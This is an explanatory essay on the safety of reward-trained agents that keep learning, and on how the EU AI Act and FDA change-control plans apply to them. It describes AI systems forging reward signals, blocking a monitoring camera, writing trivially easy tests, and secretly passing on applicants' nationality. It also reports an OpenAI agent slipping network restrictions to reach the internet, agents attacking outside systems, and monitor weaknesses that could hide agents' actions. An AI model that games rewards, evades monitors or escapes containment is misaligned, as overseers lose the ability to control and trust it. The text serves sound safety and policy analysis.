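Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn how the queue works and what Ahmed wants, but would join only if they wanted ice cream themselves. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, especially people they admire. Byrnes attributes that pull to the human reward function, not to understanding Ahmed. Just as hunters can understand the animals they are about to kill, an agent could use its world model to predict a user's feelings very accurately without caring about them.

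Rewarding an agent for cooperation may not fix this. If cooperating is in its interest in 95% of situations, it can learn to cooperate in those and not in the other 5%. Byrnes says that attempts to teach empathy to sociopaths made them better at faking it.

Self-interest can keep the peace as long as both sides gain more from trading than from fighting. Byrnes points out that European colonists could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land and goods. In contrast, people look after pets and retired parents who produce nothing, because they like having them around. If AI systems could run an economy without people, people would be relying on the AIs to feel that kind of affection for them.

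Language models get their considerate habits from pretraining, without reward. Byrnes therefore accepts a language model's apparent niceness as some evidence about how it will behave, with several caveats. An agent trained by reward alone would observe the same kindness in people and learn only that they behave that way.

How far this premise applies depends on how the agent is built. Silver and Sutton's agents could start from a language model, as Cursor's do. They would then begin with considerate habits, which later rewards might gradually weaken. The premise applies fully to the superlearner that Silver's company plans, if investors are right that it will involve no pretraining or imitation.

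### A choice among unsafe reward functions

Silver and Sutton could reply that their scheme is designed to replace a bad reward function. Byrnes stresses that their essay is vague, but he understands the scheme roughly as one in which the user presses a "good" or "bad" button, and a small learning system uses the presses to set the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as body mass index, profits and likes. He objects that, whatever the weights, a capable agent could satisfy the resulting reward function by harmful means. He calls the whole range of possible reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a cleverer way of choosing among them doesn't help.

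The earlier example of night walks supports this objection, but only because the agent there could not forge its readings. A complaint changed the weights on three signals, and the agent switched to a better plan. If the agent could forge the readings, it would also have a plan C, in which each signal shows 1.0. Plan C would earn 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1 before the complaint and 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1 after it, while the other plans never earn more than 0.54. Changing the weights cannot lower plan C's score as long as they add up to 1.

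But a neural network can compute more than a weighted sum, and it might learn from complaints to give a low score to anything that looks like tampering. Byrnes expects the agent to find a way around that too, and he invites readers to write down any reward function so he can explain how to game it. This is a fair challenge to people who say they have a plan, but it doesn't prove that every possible function would fail.

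Byrnes makes the same objection to using the user's feedback as the overall objective, because a powerful agent could force the user to approve.

### Sutton's view of the danger

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and has since played down the danger in public. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he called fear of AI "exaggerated" at a conference in the city that September, and said that certain organisations and people stoke and benefit from it. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AIs, which don't exist yet, or something that people project onto them.

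Byrnes has a good answer to that question. The essay predicts future agents' abilities by reasoning about their algorithms, so it should be possible to reason about their motives in the same way.

The disagreement is partly about values. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. Someone with this view would not automatically count an agent that people can no longer correct as a failure. But Sutton denies that he is arguing for human extinction, so he still has a reason to care whether autonomous agents would treat people well.

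### Do agents trained by reward want reward?

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, questions the idea that training with reward produces an agent that seeks reward. In his essay "Reward is not the optimization target", he argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. For example, a health agent that receives reward when its user sleeps well may get into the habit of asking about coffee and suggesting an earlier bedtime, without thinking about reward when it does either.

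People disagree about how widely this applies. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner argues that the conditions for an agent to aim at reward are too narrow to fit powerful future systems, while the writer gwern holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms aim at it. Turner's argument is most convincing for learners that simply become more likely to repeat what worked. It fits Silver and Sutton's health assistant less well, because an assistant that plans with a world model takes expected reward into account in each decision.

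A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that reinforcement might produce a collection of loose habits that never add up to a single aim, as seems true of many human values. Byrnes replied that the result is the same whether an agent is callous because it is calculating its reward or because callousness seems right to it. That answers the point about motive, but loose habits would still make his extreme examples less likely, because an agent that has got used to suggesting walks has no reason to search for the plan that produces the most steps. The risk returns if its designers add powerful planning, as Silver and Sutton want to do.

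Designers could also change what the agent does with its rewards. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats reward as evidence about what is valuable instead of as the thing to pursue. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they haven't received any reward or punishment. An agent built this way would have little to gain from forging its rewards, because a forged reward wouldn't be evidence of value. But its designers would still have to specify what the rewards are evidence of.

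### MONA: planning only as far as people can follow

Another way to remove the incentive for harmful long-term plans is to stop an agent from learning them from long-term results. Google DeepMind researchers developed a method for this, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action for its immediate score only:

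score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another AI system, predicts how useful the action will be later. Training ignores everything that happens after the current step, as if the discount factor γ were 0. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

One test used a grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera watching the hole. Pushing a box into the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward, every step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it could also block the camera with a box and then deliver both. If delivering one box takes 5 steps and blocking the camera and delivering both takes 20, the total rewards are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore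 learns to block the camera. With MONA, blocking the camera immediately loses 0.01 and earns no approval, so the agent doesn't learn to do it.

Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made the code trivial to write. Training with MONA rewarded each step in the same way, but gave the test-writing no credit for the code's later success. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so training without that instruction might go somewhat differently.

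MONA gives up strategies that people can't understand in advance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because a plan that people can't understand may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and people often can't tell which. They still think MONA could exceed human performance, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one.

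This kind of approval is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. MONA works only if approval does not depend on the consequences. Reward grounded in consequences can lead agents to surprising ways of cheating as well as to surprising discoveries. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen model completed the task, multi-step cheating came back, and agents in a loan test secretly communicated applicants' nationality.

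As a compromise, a designer could let the agent learn from the next few steps and rely on approval after that. A health agent might then learn from a week of sleep data and have less incentive to spend a year making its user dependent on it. In the grid test, however, longer horizons both improved performance and made the camera trick more common.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring and repair are still adequate. Byrnes considers it too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad news.

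### Cheating and wider misbehaviour in language models

Byrnes expects language models to behave more callously too, as reward makes up more of their training. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in its production training environments also began to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that models' scores on tests for misalignment clearly rose when they began to game their rewards, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

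One remedy, inoculation prompting, was to add instructions during training that presented the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Teaching the same idea through synthetic documents was less successful. The model's answers came to describe cheating as compatible with good behaviour, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but the model still became misaligned.

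A plausible explanation is that a language model has learned from human writing that people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways. Training it to cheat could then make it act more like such people, unless its instructions present the cheating as acceptable. An agent that had never learned from human text would lack this association, so learning to cheat might not make it dishonest in other ways, and telling it that cheating was acceptable would have no effect. But it would also start without a considerate character.

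These results therefore matter most for agents such as Composer, which start as language models and then learn from reward. A small loophole in their reward could affect their behaviour far outside the task. The experiments provide much less evidence about the agents Byrnes has in mind, whose behaviour would come almost entirely from reward.

### What copying human social drives would require

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because many people are both very capable and kind. If something in the human reward function makes kindness feel good, engineers might be able to copy it. He is trying to find out how it works and says nobody knows yet.

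The obvious approach of rewarding an agent for signs of other people's happiness and punishing it for signs of distress could teach it to control those signs without helping anyone. For example, a robot nurse that receives −1 for every minute its microphone picks up a baby's crying can avoid the punishment by comforting the baby, leaving the room or switching off the microphone. A loving parent who left the room would still be upset, because they would know the baby was crying.

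Byrnes concludes that some human rewards, which he calls "non-behaviorist", depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what they do and sense. To build one, engineers would need a mechanism that reads the agent's thoughts, recognises when it is thinking about someone's suffering, and produces a punishment in response. The agent forms its own concepts as it learns, so the mechanism would have to find the right ones and track them as they changed. This would be harder if the agent learned for years.

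Engineers would also have to decide whom the agent should care about. Human sympathy extends to animals and even teddy bears, so an artificial version might extend to other AI systems but not to people. Engineers would also have to choose the strength of each drive. Byrnes sees this as a possible advantage, since they could in principle weaken the desire for status, which evolution left strong in some people.

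Even a faithful copy of human social drives would have human weaknesses. People with compassion fatigue find feeling for others too painful, so they avoid experiences that would trigger their compassion, much as someone might avoid an addictive drug. An agent with innate compassion could learn to do the same, for instance by not checking how its users are doing. Byrnes believes people have ways of limiting this problem that might carry over to machines, but he describes human-like social drives only as possibly the least bad plan available.

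## Testing and regulating a system that keeps changing after release

An agent that keeps learning would be hard to test even if it never tried to deceive anyone. A test result applies only to the version tested, and users may have a different one by the next day. The European Union and the US medical device regulator both have rules for AI systems that change after sale, but those rules suit much narrower systems than a personal assistant that learns for years.

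### How many trials a changing model needs

Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 tasks and it fails none of them. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean result is:

chance = (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If testers run that many trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure. People might well want a limit of one in a million for fatal medical advice, which would take 3 million trials without a failure to support.

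The rule assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, which may not be true even for a model that never changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed in new ways when the company's staff used it, which the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited group use the model again.

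Continual learning multiplies the number of trials needed, because each update creates a new version to test. A model that changes every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, has 1,752 versions a year, and testing each one 3,000 times takes about 5.3 million trials. If a million users each had a copy that learned from them and changed once a day, there would be 365 million versions a year, and testing them would take more than a trillion trials.

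Nobody would repeat the whole test that often. A developer might instead run 100 trials on each version, or 175,200 trials a year. A version that failed 5% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 100 trials, but one that failed 1% of the time would have a 37% chance.

Small tests are especially bad at detecting slow decline. If the failure rate rose by 0.01 percentage points with each version, no comparison of consecutive versions would detect the change, but after a year the rate would be 17.5 points higher. Comparing every version with the original would help. The developer would have to do this routinely, because agents in experiments by Shao and colleagues became less safe while doing ordinary work.

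A small update can change behaviour a lot, so testers can't assume that old results still hold. In the earlier example of night walks, each complaint moved the weights of the reward function by a similar amount, but the agent's advice changed only with the fifth complaint.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A coding agent such as Composer would normally fall outside this category.

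Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy and robustness. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The provider must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

Suppose a lender's system approves applicants if it estimates that they have at least a 70% chance of repaying. It puts the chance at 60% for people from one district, although the true figure is 85%. The system rejects everyone from the district, so it collects no repayment data there and its estimate stays at 60%. The lender could correct the estimate by approving a random 5% of these applicants. If 2,000 people applied, the lender would make 100 loans and about 85 would be repaid, which would show that the estimate was too low.

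An assistant that flatters its users and then learns from their praise creates a similar feedback loop. It is less clear whether Article 15 covers this loop, because the provision concerns biased outputs, and a court might take "biased" to mean mainly discriminatory.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial. The provider has to describe those changes and their effect on performance in the technical documentation, and explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements.

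For example, the provider of an exam-marking system might declare that the system will be retrained every month on essays marked by teachers, and that its marks will match those of a human panel at least 90% of the time. An update that raised agreement from 91% to 93% would need no new assessment. If agreement fell to 85%, or the system began marking spoken exams, the provider could no longer rely on the declaration.

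Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale. A recital reproduced in *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these rules, lists the risks from systems that continue to learn as one reason. Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health. These reports may reveal problems that the tests missed, but only after somebody has been harmed.

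None of this has had much chance to work in practice. In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the Act's text. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

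### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of the same idea. A manufacturer normally needs a new marketing application before it makes a significant change to a device. But if its first application describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

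A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how each should affect performance.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

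The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the guidance recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It allows automatic updates and updates that differ between devices. A plan could therefore cover personal copies in principle, provided the manufacturer could test each one.

One example is Caption Guidance, software that guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and in its January 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications. Caption Guidance suits such a plan because it has one task, the heart has a set of standard views, and experts can judge whether a new version still helps users capture them.

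A hypothetical case from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the subject shows the limits of a plan. An intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its manufacturer has planned to reduce false alarms without missing more real ones. An update that does this is within the plan. But if retraining also enabled the monitor to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA before claiming this ability, even though it might be the most useful thing the software had learned.

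### An agent whose behaviour nobody can list

Silver and Sutton's agents are meant to come up with plans that no person has thought of. Under both the AI Act and the FDA's guidance, the maker is supposed to describe changes in advance, but it cannot describe a plan that the agent has not yet discovered.

A company might still be able to set limits on parts of the agent. It could declare that user feedback may change the weights on heart rate, sleep and steps only within the range 0.2 to 0.6, and then test the agent at the extremes. Testing it with most of the weight on steps would probably reveal the problem of night walks. But even within the limits on the reward function, the same weights could lead to different advice once the agent learned something new about its user or gained access to another app.

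Another option is to set requirements that every version must meet. A health adviser might always have to send users with chest pain to a doctor, and never recommend more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label. Article 43(4) leaves some room for this, because it refers to changes in performance as well as in the system. A regulator could also approve the method of updating instead of each update, using something like the FDA's modification protocol.

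These are sensible rules for known dangers, but an adviser could pass every such test and still persuade a lonely user to rely on it instead of their friends, if nobody had written a test for that. A protocol can cover most of the harms the ultrasound software could cause because there are relatively few, but a general agent can cause harm in many more ways, and the number grows as it learns.

A company might also describe its planned changes so broadly that any change would qualify, for instance by declaring that the agent will "adapt to its user". A regulator that accepted this description would not know what changes it had approved. For now, the two schemes look suitable for narrow components that learn, such as a program that detects sleep stages from a watch's data, but not for the whole agent that uses them.

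### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

All of these rules are based on the assumption that the main danger begins when a product reaches users. But on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent still in training reached outside systems during a search task. It should have had no access to the live internet. When its permitted tools did not produce the answer, it found a gap in the company's network restrictions and sent questions through it to a public chatbot.

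According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, was based on the assumptions that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

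OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that it was also reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on government websites during the summer.

The September agent had no users and was not learning from a life in the world, but its case shows that a correct reward can fail to prevent the behaviour it penalises. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty can teach a learner to avoid something only after the learner has tried it, or something similar enough. An agent that needs 20 penalties to give up a harmful action can make all 20 attempts in a sealed simulation without hurting anyone,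 but if it is learning in a hospital, it makes them on patients.

OpenAI responded by sealing the training environment more tightly. Its agents now practise on a stored copy of the web, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI had its own agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that in a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

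OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company divides a model's development into research, use by employees, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and shifts towards relying on alignment as the model gains access to the world. An agent that learned after release would be in both situations at once, because its motives would still be changing while it had access to real people and systems. There would also be no further release review, because the agent would already be in use.

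Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An accidental escape from a training environment probably would not count as such a test, so the Act may not cover it, although other laws, such as those on computer intrusion, could still apply.

### Safety cases for training that does not end

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries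 already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

The most detailed summary of the proposal is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Developers would have to explain how they train the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. Another employee would look for weaknesses in their argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the training run would pause automatically. OpenAI would also have to be ready to pause every related run if it discovered something that undermined the argument, such as a new security flaw.

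An automatic pause would have helped in September, when staff took hours to stop the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the proposal a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted developers to treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for a system that keeps learning, since a blocked attempt is evidence of what the agent may try after more practice.

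A safety case for an agent that never stopped learning would need constant revision. It might depend on the agent being unable to recognise a test, but the agent might learn to do so while in use. Its section on monitoring could also go out of date if the agent's reasoning moved away from human language. OpenAI's proposal refers to continuing a run as well as starting one, so it could apply to such an agent if the company reviewed the safety case often enough.

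OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, says that OpenAI favours measuring ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss much of what an agent learned from reward. An agent that got much better at persuading customers after release might predict ordinary text no better than before, so it could reach a dangerous level of ability without any change in its perplexity.

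### What developers can still do, and what it costs

A developer can limit what changes, for instance by letting the agent learn only through written notes, but the agent then misses skills that are hard to put into words. OpenAI instead limits the agent's experience by using a stored copy of the web, and says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. This is plausible for learning to search, but an agent can't learn from a stored website how a real customer reacts to a refund.

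Staged updates give each new version to a few users first. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and the developer sends 1% of them to the new version. Collecting 3,000 trials would take three days, so a developer who tested one version at a time could release about 122 versions a year instead of 1,752. During each test, most users would keep encountering faults that the new version had already learned to avoid. Three days would also be too short for the developer to notice that some users were becoming dependent on the agent.

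Staging doesn't work for a copy that learns from one person, because there is no larger group to protect. The developer could run the new version in the background, hidden from the user, and compare its advice with the old version's. But nobody would act on the new advice, so it would have no consequences from which to compute a grounded reward.

Rolling back to an earlier version loses the good lessons along with the bad. If an audit at the end of a month finds a fault and nobody knows when it began, the safest choice may be to discard the whole month of updates, about 144 if the agent updates every five hours. A language tutor would forget a month of its student's progress. The developer would also have to find and remove the experience that caused the fault, or the agent could learn the fault again from the same records. Restoring old weights doesn't undo the agent's actions, so it won't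 help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

Pausing learning is less drastic than switching the agent off. The developer can freeze the latest trusted version and keep it running while people investigate. But the agent can't adapt during that time, and if investigations are frequent, it spends much of its life unable to learn.

Monitoring for drift allows learning to continue, but it requires computing power and people. After the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked that company's systems during an evaluation, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' work with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI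 expects them to pause the activity.

False alarms could make that rule burdensome. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Reviewers would either interrupt the agent constantly or start dismissing alerts too quickly. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer interruptions but miss more harmful actions.

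A company that accepts these delays may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It argues that common standards would remove the disadvantage for companies that take more precautions, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments might play.
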